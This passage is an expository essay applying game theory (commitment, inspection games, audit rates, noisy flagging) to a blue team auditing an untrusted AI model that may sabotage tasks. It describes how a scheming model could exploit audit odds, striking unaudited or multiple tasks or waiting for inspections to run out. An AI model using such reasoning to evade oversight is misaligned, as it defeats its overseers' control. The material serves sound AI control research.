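The minimax strategy uses only the attacker's payoffs, and the maximin strategy uses only the defender's. In the three-target example from the beginning, the attacker gets 1 from any uncovered target and 0 from a covered one, while the defender gets 1, 2 or 3 for catching the attacker at targets 1, 2 and 3, and 0 otherwise. The maximin coverage probabilities satisfy $c_1=2c_2=3c_3$, so the defender's expected payoff is the same whichever target is attacked.

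The defender's expected payoff depends on the attacker it faces:

| | Minimax: 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Maximin: 6/11, 3/11, 2/11 |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker knows the odds** | 1 | 6/11 |
| **Attacker chooses blind, using its Nash odds** | 6/11 | 6/11 |
| **Attacker wants the worst result for the defender** | 1/3 | 6/11 |

The 1 in the top row requires the attacker to choose target 3, which the defender can bring about by covering that target very slightly less than the others. In the middle row, the attacker's Nash equilibrium probabilities are 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. Multiplying them by the defender's gains of 1, 2 and 3 gives 6/11 each time, so the defender has no reason to prefer one target to another.

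The maximin strategy does better than the minimax strategy only against an attacker who aims to hurt the defender. If the defender is right about the attacker's payoffs, the minimax strategy is at least as good, whether or not the attacker has watched. A blue team's uncertainty about the model's aims can therefore matter more than its uncertainty about what the model has read.

### Marshals who must fly whole tours

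An air marshal has to return to base, so a schedule usually covers a pair of flights. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with four flights and one marshal, who can cover either flights 1 and 2 or flights 3 and 4. The numbers are payoffs, so higher is better.

| | Defender, covered | Defender, uncovered | Attacker, covered | Attacker, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flight 1** | 10 | 9 | 2 | 5 |
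| **Flight 2** | −2 | −3 | 3 | 4 |
| **Flights 3 and 4, each** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The attacker never wants to strike flight 3 or 4. Let *q* be the probability of the first tour. Flight 1 is worth 5 − 3*q* to the attacker and flight 2 is worth 4 − *q*, so the attacker prefers flight 1 as long as *q* is below 1/2. The defender would much rather the attacker strike flight 1. The defender's best commitment is *q* = 1/2, for a payoff of 9.5, even though the marshal spends half the time on flights that nobody attacks.

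If the attacker hasn't watched, covering flights 3 and 4 achieves nothing, so the only Nash strategy is *q* = 1. The attacker then strikes flight 2 and the defender gets −2.

A defender who is unsure whether the attacker has watched can compare what switching from *q* = 1/2 to *q* = 1 would gain or lose. The switch gains half a unit if the attacker hasn't watched, whichever flight they attack, and loses 11.5 if they have. The even split is therefore better whenever the probability that the attacker has watched is above 1/24, or about 4 per cent.

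The conflict would disappear if the marshal could leave flight 1 unprotected on some tours. The marshal could then take the first tour every time but protect flight 1 on only two tours out of three. This would give the defender 9.67 against an informed attacker, and it is also a Nash strategy. Korzhyk and colleagues consider having marshals fly some legs as civilians, but the marshals would have to commit to not intervening in a hijacking on those legs, and the attacker would have to believe it. A blue team may find this easier, because software can hide part of a session from a reviewer who would normally read all of it, which prevents the reviewer from acting on that part.

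Korzhyk and colleagues also propose a larger game for cases where the conflict remains. The attacker observes the defender's odds with a known probability, and the defender chooses those odds without knowing whether the attacker will observe them. The result is a Stackelberg equilibrium if the probability is one and a Nash equilibrium if it is zero. For probabilities in between, the defender's best odds may belong to neither equilibrium. But a Stackelberg strategy that is also a Nash strategy remains an equilibrium choice at every probability, so a defender with such a strategy doesn't need to estimate the probability.

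### An attacker who can strike several targets

An AI model may work on many tasks at once, so it could sabotage more than one. The theorems above assume a single attack. Without that assumption, the link between Stackelberg and Nash strategies can fail, even if each audit covers only one task. The following example is from Korzhyk and colleagues, with tasks in place of targets and the defender's payoffs restated as losses. The blue team has one audit.

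| | Blue team's loss if audited | Blue team's loss if unaudited | Model's payoff if audited | Model's payoff if unaudited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Task 1** | 10 | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| **Tasks 2 and 3, each** | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

If the model can sabotage only one task, the blue team should audit task 1 with probability 2/3 and each of the others with probability 1/6, whether or not the model knows these probabilities.

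If the model can sabotage two tasks and knows the audit probabilities, the same probabilities are still best. They make task 1 just unattractive enough that the model chooses tasks 2 and 3, and the blue team loses 2 × 3 × 5/6 = 5.

If the model doesn't know the audit odds, auditing task 1 can't steer it elsewhere. Auditing task 1 saves only one unit when the model sabotages it. At least one of the other two tasks has at least a one-half chance of being sabotaged, so auditing that task saves at least 1.5 on average. The blue team therefore never audits task 1 in the Nash equilibrium. The model always sabotages task 1 and one of the other two, chosen at random, and the blue team loses 11 + 1.5 = 12.5 on average.

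The blue team should again lean towards the commitment if it is unsure whether the model knows the odds. Using the odds 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 raises the loss from 12.5 to about 12.8 if the model plays its Nash strategy, but lowers it to 5 if the model knows the odds.

The best commitment can still be a Nash strategy when the attacker can strike several targets. With three identical targets, for example, covering each with probability 1/3 is both, whether the attacker can strike one target or two.

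Korzhyk and colleagues tested how common the conflict is by generating 1,000 random ten-target games for each combination of four settings: the number of attacks, patrols, schedules and targets per schedule. Payoffs were random whole numbers between −10 and 10, with coverage always helping the defender and hurting the attacker. For each game, they computed a Stackelberg strategy, then used a linear program to look for attack probabilities that would make it part of a Nash equilibrium.

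With one attack and one target per schedule, such odds always existed, as the theorem requires. With one attack and schedules of two or three targets, they were missing in fewer than 6 per cent of games, and this share fell to zero as the number of available schedules grew. They were missing much more often with two or three attacks, across a wide range of other settings. The schedules were random sets of targets, and real bundles of flights or tasks might behave differently. Still, a blue team has more reason to worry about a model that can attack on several tasks than about audits that come in bundles.

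### A slightly unreliable view of the leader

So far the attacker has either known the odds exactly or not at all. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even a slight chance that the follower misperceives the leader's action can destroy the advantage of moving first. The argument is easiest to follow in a game that Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, built to test it. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first, in German marks.

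| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The follower always wants to match the leader. If the follower sees the leader's action perfectly, the leader plays S, the follower matches it, and the leader gets 4.80. When they move simultaneously, the leader prefers C whatever the follower does, so both play C and the leader gets 3.20.

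Now suppose the follower's signal is wrong one time in a hundred. A follower who is certain that the leader plays S will treat a signal of C as an error and play S anyway. But then the leader can switch to C and get 6.40. So S cannot be part of an equilibrium in which neither side randomises, and the only such equilibrium is for both to play C. The same reasoning works for any error rate above zero.

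Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this conclusion depends on excluding mixed strategies. The game also has an equilibrium in which the leader plays S with probability $1-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate. A signal of C is then equally likely to be a true C or a mistaken S, so the follower is indifferent and can randomise. It always plays S after a signal of S, and after a signal of C it plays S with probability

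$$\frac{1-4\varepsilon}{2-4\varepsilon}.$$

These odds also leave the leader indifferent. The leader's expected payoff falls from 4.78 with an error rate of 1 per cent to 4.60 with 10 per cent, so the advantage shrinks gradually.

Huck and Müller tested both predictions on students in Berlin, who changed partners every round. With 1 per cent noise, 13 of 20 leaders chose S in the first round and 19 of 20 in the fifth. With 10 per cent noise, the number rose from 7 to 14 of 20 over five rounds. In a separate ten-round session with the same noise, it rose from 3 to 9 of 11. Most followers believed the signal, and the leaders learned to rely on this. The result favours van Damme and Hurkens's prediction, although the followers received too few signals of C to test the formula precisely.

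Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found that in games with more players, a small amount of noise can eliminate some outcomes of the noise-free game. Except in games with specially chosen payoffs, the noisy game always has an outcome close to at least one of the noise-free outcomes.

Commitment can also lose its value when observing it is costly. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, if the follower has to pay even a small amount to observe the leader's action, the leader does no better than if nobody could observe it. A follower who can already predict the action has no reason to pay to see it, and if the follower isn't watching, the leader has no reason to stick to it. Commitment regains its value if the follower is less than fully rational.

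These results give a blue team another reason to make its protocol binding. If it isn't binding, a model that reasons from the blue team's incentives might dismiss weak evidence of an audit as an error. Even a model that knows the protocol is binding may misjudge the odds of an audit.

### Learning the odds from past draws

A model could learn the audit odds from a policy document, from training or from its own experience in deployment. A document can give the exact probabilities, though it may be out of date. The model could see thousands of audits in training, but the odds might differ in deployment. A model that relies on experience may have seen only a few draws.

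*Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (Muthukumar and Sahai, 2019) analyses a follower who sees a limited number of draws and treats the observed frequencies as the true odds. In a zero-sum game, the leader can safely keep its usual strategy, because the follower's mistakes can only help the leader. In the three-task audit game, the best odds make every task worth the same to the model, so its beliefs about the odds make no difference.

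In general-sum games, imperfect observation can hurt the leader more. In one of Muthukumar and Sahai's examples, the leader gets *p* if it plays its first action with a probability *p* of at most one half, and −*p* if the probability is higher, because the follower's reply changes. The best commitment is *p* = 1/2, for a payoff of 1/2. But a follower who estimates *p* from a sample, however large, will overestimate it about half the time, so the leader's average payoff falls to zero.

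They prove that this happens in every game where the leader has two actions, its best commitment is mixed, and its payoff jumps at that commitment. The leader can remedy this by moving the odds slightly inside the region where the follower gives the desired reply. The margin can shrink as the number of observations grows, and the leader's payoff then approaches the Stackelberg payoff. In random security games with five targets, the adjusted odds did much better on average than the exact Stackelberg odds, even with a very large number of observations.

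The police guarding targets A and B are in this position. An attacker who has watched some past shifts will strike B if the patrol covered A in more than 5/8 of those shifts, and A otherwise. The expected losses below follow from the binomial distribution.

| Past shifts observed | Loss if A's coverage is 5/8 | Best coverage of A | Loss with the best coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10** | 3.2 | 0.38 | 1.35 |
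| **100** | 3.5 | 0.50 | 1.02 |
| **10,000** | 3.5 | 0.61 | 0.79 |

With coverage of 5/8, the police lose more to the half-informed attacker than to one who knows the odds exactly (about 0.75) or one who chooses blind in equilibrium (1.67). A blue team that expects its model to learn from experience should therefore publish the exact odds or keep a margin suited to the number of audits the model has seen.

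Muthukumar and Sahai show that if the leader instead tries to profit from the follower's confusion, the most it can gain over the Stackelberg payoff shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of observations.

### Paying to simulate the other side

A player that can run a copy of its opponent doesn't need past observations. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study games in which one player can pay to simulate the other and learn its exact action. In their main example, Alice considers letting an AI system from the company Bobble manage her savings of $100,000. If the system cooperates, she and Bobble each gain $25,000. If it defects, Bobble takes her savings and all the profit, a total of $150,000. Without simulation, Alice expects Bobble to defect, so she declines.

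Now Bobble shares some of the source code, and Alice can spend $7,000 to simulate the system and find out what it will do. She can't simulate every time in equilibrium, because Bobble would then always cooperate and she could save the fee. In the equilibrium with trade, she simulates with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts Bobble without checking, while Bobble defects 7 per cent of the time. Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble $25,000.

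Lowering the fee to $1,000 would reduce Bobble's defection rate to 1 per cent, but Alice would still simulate with probability 5/6. That probability has to keep Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and Bobble's payoffs don't depend on her fee. A blue team that finds a cheaper way to test its model could likewise see better behaviour without testing more often.

In zero-sum games, simulation can benefit only the simulator. A blue team facing a purely hostile model would therefore want to simulate the model, but has nothing to gain from letting the model simulate the protocol, especially if that reveals the random draw. Kovařík and colleagues also assume that the simulated agent can't tell a simulation from the real situation, and that the simulator later deals with the same agent it simulated. They expect the first assumption to become harder to satisfy as AI agents grow more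 capable.

A simulation may also reveal only the odds of each action. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues, 2025) analyses this case in a version of the trust game where Alice deals with a robot. Cooperation gives each side $20,000, and defection costs Alice $100,000. Once she has paid to learn the robot's odds, she will trust it if it cooperates more than five times in six. Its owner therefore has no reason to make it cooperate much more often than that. But at five in six, her expected gain from trusting it is zero, so she can't recover the fee. She therefore never simulates, and again no trade takes place.

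Cooperation becomes possible again if Alice can also trust the robot partially. Under partial trust, cooperation earns each side $10,000 and defection costs her only $25,000. She then prefers full trust only if the robot cooperates at least 88 per cent of the time. The robot's owner wants full trust and usually sends a robot that just meets this standard, which leaves Alice enough profit to cover a low fee. The example suggests that a blue team that can measure only how often a model misbehaves should have more than two levels of access. If the team can only deploy the model fully or reject it, a model that randomises could misbehave at almost the highest rate the team would tolerate.

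## Arms-control inspection: deterrence by an announced audit rate

An arms-control inspector mainly wants the other side to comply with the treaty, and the threat of a penalty may achieve that with very few inspections. The mathematics goes back to a RAND memorandum by Dresher (1962), *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*. Its inspector can examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as products from an assembly line when a treaty limits military production, or tremors when a treaty bans nuclear tests. A blue team with a few audits to spread over many tasks has the same problem.

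### Few inspections, many periods

Dresher's zero-sum game lasts *n* periods, and the inspector has *m* inspections. In each period the inspector decides whether to use one, while the violator decides whether to break the treaty, which it will do at most once. The violator sees every inspection and so knows how many are left. An inspection catches a violation only if both happen in the same period. The violator gains 1 from an undetected violation, loses 1 if caught and gets 0 for complying throughout.

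Let $L(n,m)$ be the inspector's expected loss. It is 1 if no inspections are left, and 0 if there are enough for every remaining period. In between, the losses in the current period form a small game:

| | Comply for now | Violate now |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspect** | $L(n-1,m-1)$ | −1 |
| **Don't inspect** | $L(n-1,m)$ | 1 |

If the inspector inspects with probability *p*, an immediate violation is worth 1 − 2*p* to the violator. The best *p* makes this equal to the value of waiting, which gives $p=(1-L(n,m))/2$ and

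$$L(n,m)=\frac{L(n-1,m-1)+L(n-1,m)}{2+L(n-1,m-1)-L(n-1,m)}.$$

With two periods and one inspection, for example, the loss is (1 + 0)/(2 + 1 − 0) = 1/3. Each later row of the table can be computed from the row above it.

| Periods left | 1 inspection | 2 inspections | 3 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| **3** | 1/2 | 1/7 | 0 |
| **4** | 3/5 | 3/11 | 1/15 |
| **5** | 2/3 | 3/8 | 2/13 |

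Dresher also found a formula that gives these values directly:

$$L(n,m)=\binom{n-1}{m}\Big/\sum_{i=0}^{m}\binom{n}{i}.$$

With three periods and one inspection, the inspector should use it with probability 1/4 in each of the first two periods and 1/2 in the last. The last period gets more weight because a violator can wait for the inspection and then violate safely, and holding the inspection back makes waiting less attractive.

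A blue team usually won't know whether a task it didn't audit contained sabotage. This doesn't matter in Dresher's game, because the inspector's choices have no effect once the only violation has succeeded. The inspector can therefore act as if the violation were still to come. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) extends the result to several violations with different rewards, such as thefts of nuclear material where the last one completes a bomb. The optimal inspection probability still depends only on the numbers of periods and inspections left, as long as the penalty is always the same multiple of the reward at stake. With five periods, two inspections and equal rewards, the inspector should inspect the first period with probability 5/16, whether the other side plans one violation or three. The expected loss is 0.375 for one violation and 0.625 for three.

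These results assume that the game ends when the inspector catches a violation. In *On the Inspection Game*, Ferguson and Melolidakis analyse a version in which it continues. Each day a firm must dispose of a truckload of toxic waste. Legal disposal costs 1/2, and dumping the load in the river costs 1 if the inspector is watching and nothing otherwise. With twenty days and a single inspection, the inspector should use it on the first day with probability one half. With a lower daily rate, the inspector risks reaching the last day with the inspection unused, and with a higher one, the inspector uses it up before the firm has paid for much legal disposal.

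### What the inspector gains by announcing the odds

In practice, a caught violation is bad for both sides, because the inspector wanted the treaty to prevent violations. In *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, Maschler (1966) therefore dropped the zero-sum assumption and let the inspector announce a mixed strategy in advance. The other side can't make a matching announcement, because it has promised to comply and can't openly threaten to violate the treaty.

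Take two periods and one inspection again, and suppose the inspector loses 1 from an undetected violation and 1/2 from a caught one. If both sides choose at the same time, the inspector inspects in the first period with probability 1/3, the other side violates in that period with probability 2/3, and the inspector's expected loss is 2/3. If the inspector announces that same inspection probability in advance, the other side is indifferent and can comply in the first period. It then violates in the second period only if the inspector has already used the inspection. The inspector's expected loss falls to 1/3, and the other side's expected payoff is still 1/3.

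Von Stengel proves that this pattern holds for any number of periods and inspections. The inspector announces the same odds as in simultaneous play, and the other side complies as long as any inspections remain, so the inspector never catches a violation. Maschler noted that a slightly higher inspection rate would make the other side strictly prefer to comply. To make the commitment believable, von Stengel imagines using a roulette wheel with verifiable odds to decide whether to inspect. In the survey *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995), this kind of leadership "is shown to apply naturally" to inspection.

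### Deterrence with a 10 per cent audit rate

The gain from announcing the audit rate can be much larger when the penalty is heavy. Suppose an untrusted model gains 1 from a violation that nobody audits and loses 9 from one that an audit catches. The blue team loses 1 if it audits, which prevents any harm, and 20 if a violation goes unaudited. Each cell lists the blue team's loss first and the model's payoff second.

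| | Model complies | Model violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Audit** | 1, 0 | 1, −9 |
| **No audit** | 0, 0 | 20, 1 |

If the blue team audits with probability *p*, the model's expected payoff from a violation is (1 − *p*) − 9*p* = 1 − 10*p*, which is negative for any *p* above 10 per cent. The blue team can therefore deter the model by announcing a rate just over 10 per cent, and its only loss is about 0.1 per task from auditing.

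If the two sides choose at the same time, the blue team won't audit a model that it expects to comply, and a model that expects no audits will violate. In equilibrium, the blue team audits 10 per cent of the time, which makes the model indifferent between complying and violating. The model violates with a probability *q* that makes the blue team's expected loss the same whether or not it audits, so 20*q* = 1 and *q* is 5 per cent. The blue team's expected loss is 1, ten times its loss with an announced rate, even though the audit rate is almost the same.

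A blue team that plans for the worst possible reply must assume a violation every time. Its loss is then *p* + 20(1 − *p*), which is smallest when it audits everything (*p* = 1). The maximin strategy therefore also gives a loss of 1.

| | Audit rate | Violation rate | Blue team's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Announced rate** | just over 10% | 0 | about 0.1 |
| **Simultaneous play** | 10% | 5% | 1 |
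| **Maximin** | 100% | any | 1 |
| **Announced rate, but the model has nothing to lose** | just over 10% | 100% | about 18.1 |

The last row shows the dangerous case, in which the penalty doesn't lower the model's payoff. The model then violates every time, and the blue team loses 0.1 on audits and 0.9 × 20 = 18 on violations.

A heavier penalty helps the blue team only if it can commit to an audit rate. Raising the model's penalty from 9 to 19 lowers the deterrent rate to 5 per cent and the blue team's expected loss under the announced policy to 0.05. In simultaneous play the audit rate also falls to 5 per cent, but the model still violates 5 per cent of the time and the blue team still loses 1. That violation rate depends only on the blue team's loss from running an audit relative to the harm the audit prevents, so reducing the loss from each audit would lower it, but a heavier penalty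 would not.

### Why the rate has to be just over the threshold

At exactly 10 per cent the model is indifferent, and if it breaks the tie against the blue team, the loss is 18.1. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) makes a similar worst-case assumption about fraud. Many agents make claims that determine their payments, and a principal commits to an audit probability for each kind of claim. If several equilibria are possible, the paper assumes the agents end up in the one worst for the principal.

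In their example, half of the applicants qualify for a payment of 1 and half for a payment of 2. An audit costs 1, and a false claim costs the applicant 4 if an audit exposes it. If false claims are audited with probability *p*, an applicant who qualifies for 1 can expect 2 − 4*p* from lying and 1 from telling the truth, so an audit rate above 1/4 deters lying. Just above 1/4 the principal's payoff is close to 1.875, but at exactly 1/4 it may be as low as 0.25. As in the earlier two-by-two game, no exact optimum exists. Das and colleagues give a fast algorithm that gets as close to the limit as the principal likes.

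They also prove that a heavier penalty or a cheaper audit never hurts a principal who can commit. If the penalty doubles, the principal can halve the audit rate without changing the agents' incentives.

A fixed budget of audits adds another risk, because the audit rate falls as more people claim the higher payment. Suppose there are 100 applicants in the example and the principal can carry out 20 audits. If everyone is honest, 50 people claim the higher payment and the principal can audit 40 per cent of them, which is enough to deter lying. If everyone claims the higher payment, the rate drops to 20 per cent, which is too low. Either situation can sustain itself, but with more than 25 audits the principal can rule out the second. A blue team that audits only certain requests, such as those for extra permissions, has the same weakness if many copies of a model start making them at once. It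 needs enough reviewers to maintain its deterrent rate even then.

If each audit has a cost and there is no budget limit, adapting audit rates to incoming claims has no advantage over fixed rates, as long as penalties don't rise proportionally faster than payments from one kind of claim to the next.

### Does a model have anything to lose?

Under commitment theory, the blue team should audit one task in ten, while under the zero-sum approach it should audit all of them. The game isn't zero-sum, because when an audit is certain, a violation lowers the model's payoff by 9 without further lowering the blue team's. The blue team can rely on the lower audit rate only if a penalty matters to the model.

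An announced audit rate may well not deter an AI model the way it deters a company. A fine works on a company because the company wants to keep its money, and a model that wants only to cause harm has no such stake. Shutting the model down or retraining it takes away its later chances to cause harm. That threat may make it wait for a better moment, but can't make it comply for good, because on its last task it has no later chances to protect. In Dresher's game, the violator's expected gain depends heavily on the penalty. With five periods and two inspections, a violator who loses 1 if caught expects to gain 0.375. The expected gain rises to 0.6 if getting caught only ends the game, and falls to about 0.04 if the penalty is 9.

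On the other hand, a model may want something the blue team controls, such as computing time, continued deployment or the preservation of its present goals. The blue team could make these depend on good conduct. *Contracts with Inspections* (Ezra, Leonardi and Russo, 2024) studies penalties that consist only of withheld payment. In its example, careful work costs the agent 0.35 and always succeeds, and success is worth 1 to the principal. Sloppy work costs the agent 0.1 and succeeds half the time, and doing nothing succeeds one time in ten. Without inspections, the principal must pay 0.5 for success to get careful work, and keeps 0.5. Always inspecting, at a cost of 0.1, lowers the required payment to 0.35 and leaves the principal 0.55.

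The paper gives a value of about 0.61 for random inspection at the same payment, but the agent would then do better by doing nothing and hoping to succeed by luck. Allowing for this, the principal should pay 0.375 and inspect one time in three. This leaves the principal with about 0.59, which is still better than either alternative. The slightly higher payment gives the agent something to lose. A blue team could likewise offer a model something it values and withdraw it after a violation, though the team would have to know what the model values.

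How sure does the blue team have to be? Let *r* be the probability that the model has nothing to lose and always violates. With an audit rate *p* above 10 per cent, the expected loss is

$$p+20r(1-p).$$

If *r* is below 5 per cent, the blue team should audit just over 10 per cent of tasks, and if *r* is above 5 per cent it should audit everything. No rate in between is better than both. If an unaudited violation cost 1,000 instead of 20, the blue team would have to be 99.9 per cent sure that the penalty worked before choosing the lower rate.

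Handling uncertainty about the size of the penalty takes much less auditing. An audit rate of 25 per cent deters any model that loses more than 3 if caught, and a rate of 50 per cent deters any that loses more than 1. These rates reduce the auditor's payoff by 0.25 and 0.5, still well below the reduction from auditing everything. So it makes sense to add a generous margin to the audit rate if the model probably cares about the penalty, but only a full audit is safe against a model that doesn't care at all.

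### Penalties in training

Training is another way to penalise a model. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, start from Gary Becker's 1968 theory of crime, in which offenders weigh their gain against the chance and severity of punishment. They apply it to two language models, a solver that answers questions and an auditor that decides whether to challenge the answers. They use "incentive" to mean only that training makes a behaviour more likely, so the solver doesn't need to think about rewards.

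Suppose the solver gains $\Omega$ from misbehaving, and its reward drops by *D* if an audit exposes this. The auditor gets $r_{\text{catch}}$ for exposing misbehaviour, pays $r_{\text{audit}}$ for each audit and loses a further $r_{\text{fp}}$ if the answer was good. In equilibrium,

$$\Pr(\text{audit})=\frac{\Omega}{D},\qquad \Pr(\text{good answer})=\frac{r_{\text{catch}}-r_{\text{audit}}}{r_{\text{catch}}+r_{\text{fp}}}.$$

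With a gain of 1 and a drop of 10 for the solver, and a reward of 20 for a catch, an audit cost of 1 and no penalty for false alarms for the auditor, the solver misbehaves 5 per cent of the time and the auditor checks 10 per cent of answers, as in simultaneous play above. A harsher penalty for the solver again reduces only the audit rate. A penalty of 5 for the auditor for each false alarm would raise the rate of misbehaviour to 24 per cent.

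Agarwal and colleagues show that models that learn gradually don't in general converge to this equilibrium. They therefore add a controller that keeps changing the rewards. It tries eight reward schemes and increasingly favours those that lead to good results on a separate set of problems.

The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to write code. The solver either wrote a program or declined, and the auditor either wrote a test meant to expose a bug or declined. With the controller, the share of all answers that were wrong programs fell from 62 to 29 per cent during training. With fixed rewards, or with the solver trained alone, it stayed at about 60 per cent or higher. On 400 new problems from another benchmark, wrong programs made up 57 per cent of answers with the controller and 84 per cent with a simple fixed reward for correct code. But the solver trained with the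 controller declined far more often than the one trained with the fixed reward, so it solved fewer of the new problems.

The experiment used one training run per method. It shows that well-chosen rewards can make a small model give fewer wrong answers, but it didn't test deterrence as the 10 per cent example describes it. Wrong code is usually a mistake, and nobody told the solver the audit odds to see whether it would weigh them against a penalty. This kind of penalty also works only while training continues. A deployed model with fixed weights may keep the habits it learned, but penalties for further violations no longer change it.

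### When predictable inspections are better

In Dresher's game, an inspector has to be unpredictable because each inspection covers only the current period. Other inspections, such as a review of a model's complete logs, also uncover past misconduct. The model then can't avoid detection by behaving well on the day of the review, and a fixed schedule can be better.

*Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball and Knoepfle, 2023) analyses a long project that ends in either a breakthrough or a breakdown. The agent can work or shirk, and the principal ends the project if an inspection reveals shirking. If work mainly speeds up breakthroughs, the cheapest way to keep the agent working is to inspect at regular intervals. If work mainly prevents breakdowns, the cheapest way is to inspect at random, at a constant rate, so that an inspection is equally likely at any moment. Using the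 wrong kind of schedule can cost many times more.

In a simplified example, an honest agent's project has a 50 per cent chance of still running on a fixed inspection date. The principal could instead flip a coin between an earlier date, which the project has a 75 per cent chance of reaching, and a later one, which it has a 25 per cent chance of reaching. The expected cost is the same, because the principal pays only for inspections that take place and the chance of one taking place is still 50 per cent.

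If shirking causes breakdowns, the shirker's project is less likely to last until an inspection. Suppose its chance of reaching any date is the square of the honest project's chance. An inspection on the fixed date then catches the shirker with probability 0.25, and one on a date chosen by the coin flip does so with probability 0.31, because the early date often comes before the breakdown. If shirking instead delays success, the shirker's project lasts longer. Suppose its chance of reaching any date is now the square root of the honest project's chance. The probabilities become 0.71 for the fixed date and 0.68 for the coin flip.

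On this reasoning, a blue team should review a research project on a schedule if it worries that the model will stall, and at random times if it worries about recklessness that could suddenly end the project.

Ball and Knoepfle also consider shirking that doesn't always leave evidence. A second inspection soon after the first is then unlikely to find anything new, so the principal should space inspections out. If evidence is rare enough, regular inspections are best even for preventing breakdowns. If evidence is common, the best policy starts with a fixed period without inspections after each inspection. When that period ends, there is some chance of an immediate inspection, and after that inspections occur at random at a constant rate.

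### An inspector who cannot commit

An announced audit rate, like the commitment in the two-by-two game, deters the model only if it is binding. A broken commitment is especially easy to hide when audits are random, because the model may never detect a skipped audit.

A predictable schedule can also help because it lets the agent notice when the principal misses an inspection. *Relational Enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) models an agent that works to stay in compliance with a standard, where lapses persist long enough for later inspections to find them. If the principal misses a scheduled inspection, the agent concludes that the principal has stopped watching and stops making an effort. The principal keeps to the schedule to avoid this. The agent works as hard as possible and reports its own lapses. While a reported lapse lasts, the agent pays a smaller fine than if an inspection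 had found it, and the principal suspends inspections until the agent reports that it is back in compliance.

This works only if inspections can find old violations. If each audit covers one task, a model that knows the schedule can misbehave on the others.

A principal may also want to keep monitoring when violations seem unlikely, so that it learns when they become possible. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) models violations that are possible only at certain times, for example while hackers are circulating a new exploit. The principal can't observe directly whether violations are possible, and learns this only by catching them. If it monitors only when past detections make this worthwhile in the short run, it stops when things seem safe and misses the change when violations become possible again. Its expected loss is then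 the same as if it ignored the data completely.

A principal who also values the information from monitoring will monitor more than its immediate interest requires. Agents who expect this commit fewer violations, so valuing information partly substitutes for commitment. A heavier penalty then reduces violations as well as monitoring, whereas with a short-sighted principal it reduces only monitoring, as in simultaneous play. But Che and colleagues find that the whole benefit disappears if the agents can see the same record of detections as the principal.

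Random inspections remain cheaper than scheduled ones for a principal who can commit, and Wagner and Knoepfle suggest ways to make commitment possible. One is to have separate bodies plan the inspections and carry them out, so that those who bear the cost of an inspection don't decide whether it happens. Another is to inspect a random sample of cases and keep public, verifiable records. A single skipped audit is hard to notice, but a blue team that promised to audit a random 10 per cent of 10,000 tasks should have a record of about 1,000 audits, and could not attribute a total of 600 to chance.

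## Audits triggered by a noisy score, and the cost of a leaked draw

Dresher's inspector had no reason to suspect one period more than another, but a blue team often has some evidence about which actions to audit. A monitoring program can score each of the untrusted model's actions for suspicion, and reviewers can then audit the ones that score high. The score is noisy, so some honest actions score high and some hostile ones score low.

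A false alarm is an honest action that the blue team flags for an audit, and a missed detection is a hostile action that it does not flag. If an audit always reveals the truth, as assumed earlier, the only mistakes come from choosing what to audit.

False alarms use up reviewers' time. If one action in a hundred is hostile, and the blue team flags 10 per cent of honest actions and 30 per cent of hostile ones, about 97 of every 100 flags are false alarms. In *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026) study a regulator whose staff must review whatever an AI monitor flags. They find that when staff are scarce, the false-positive rate matters as much as the intensity of detection. A blue team might therefore set a false-alarm budget, a limit on the share of honest actions it flags. The examples here use a budget of 10 per cent.

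### The best rule for a given budget

Let $f_0(s)$ be the probability that an honest action gets the score *s*, and $f_1(s)$ the probability that a hostile action does. A flagging rule $\varphi$ gives the probability $\varphi(s)$ of flagging an action with that score. Its false-alarm rate and detection rate are

$$A(\varphi)=\sum_s \varphi(s)f_0(s),\qquad D(\varphi)=\sum_s \varphi(s)f_1(s),$$

with integrals in place of sums if the score is continuous. The blue team wants the highest detection rate that its budget allows.

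Neyman and Pearson (1933) solved this problem in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. The best rule depends on the likelihood ratio $f_1(s)/f_0(s)$, which measures how much more likely a hostile action is to produce the score *s* than an honest one. The rule flags every action whose ratio is above some threshold *k* and none whose ratio is below it. At exactly *k* it may flag with a fixed probability, chosen to use up the budget. Statisticians often call this result the fundamental lemma of their subject, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Neyman-Pearson lemma*.

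The proof takes a few lines. Let $\varphi^*$ be the rule just described and $\varphi$ any other rule within the budget. Where $f_1(s)$ is larger than $kf_0(s)$, the rule $\varphi^*$ flags with certainty, so $\varphi$ can't flag more often. Where it is smaller, $\varphi^*$ never flags, so $\varphi$ can't flag less often. Either way,

$$\big(\varphi^*(s)-\varphi(s)\big)\big(f_1(s)-kf_0(s)\big)\ \ge\ 0,$$

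and adding this up over all scores gives

$$D(\varphi^*)-D(\varphi)\ \ge\ k\,\big(A(\varphi^*)-A(\varphi)\big).$$

The right-hand side can't be negative, because $\varphi^*$ uses the whole budget and $\varphi$ uses no more than that.

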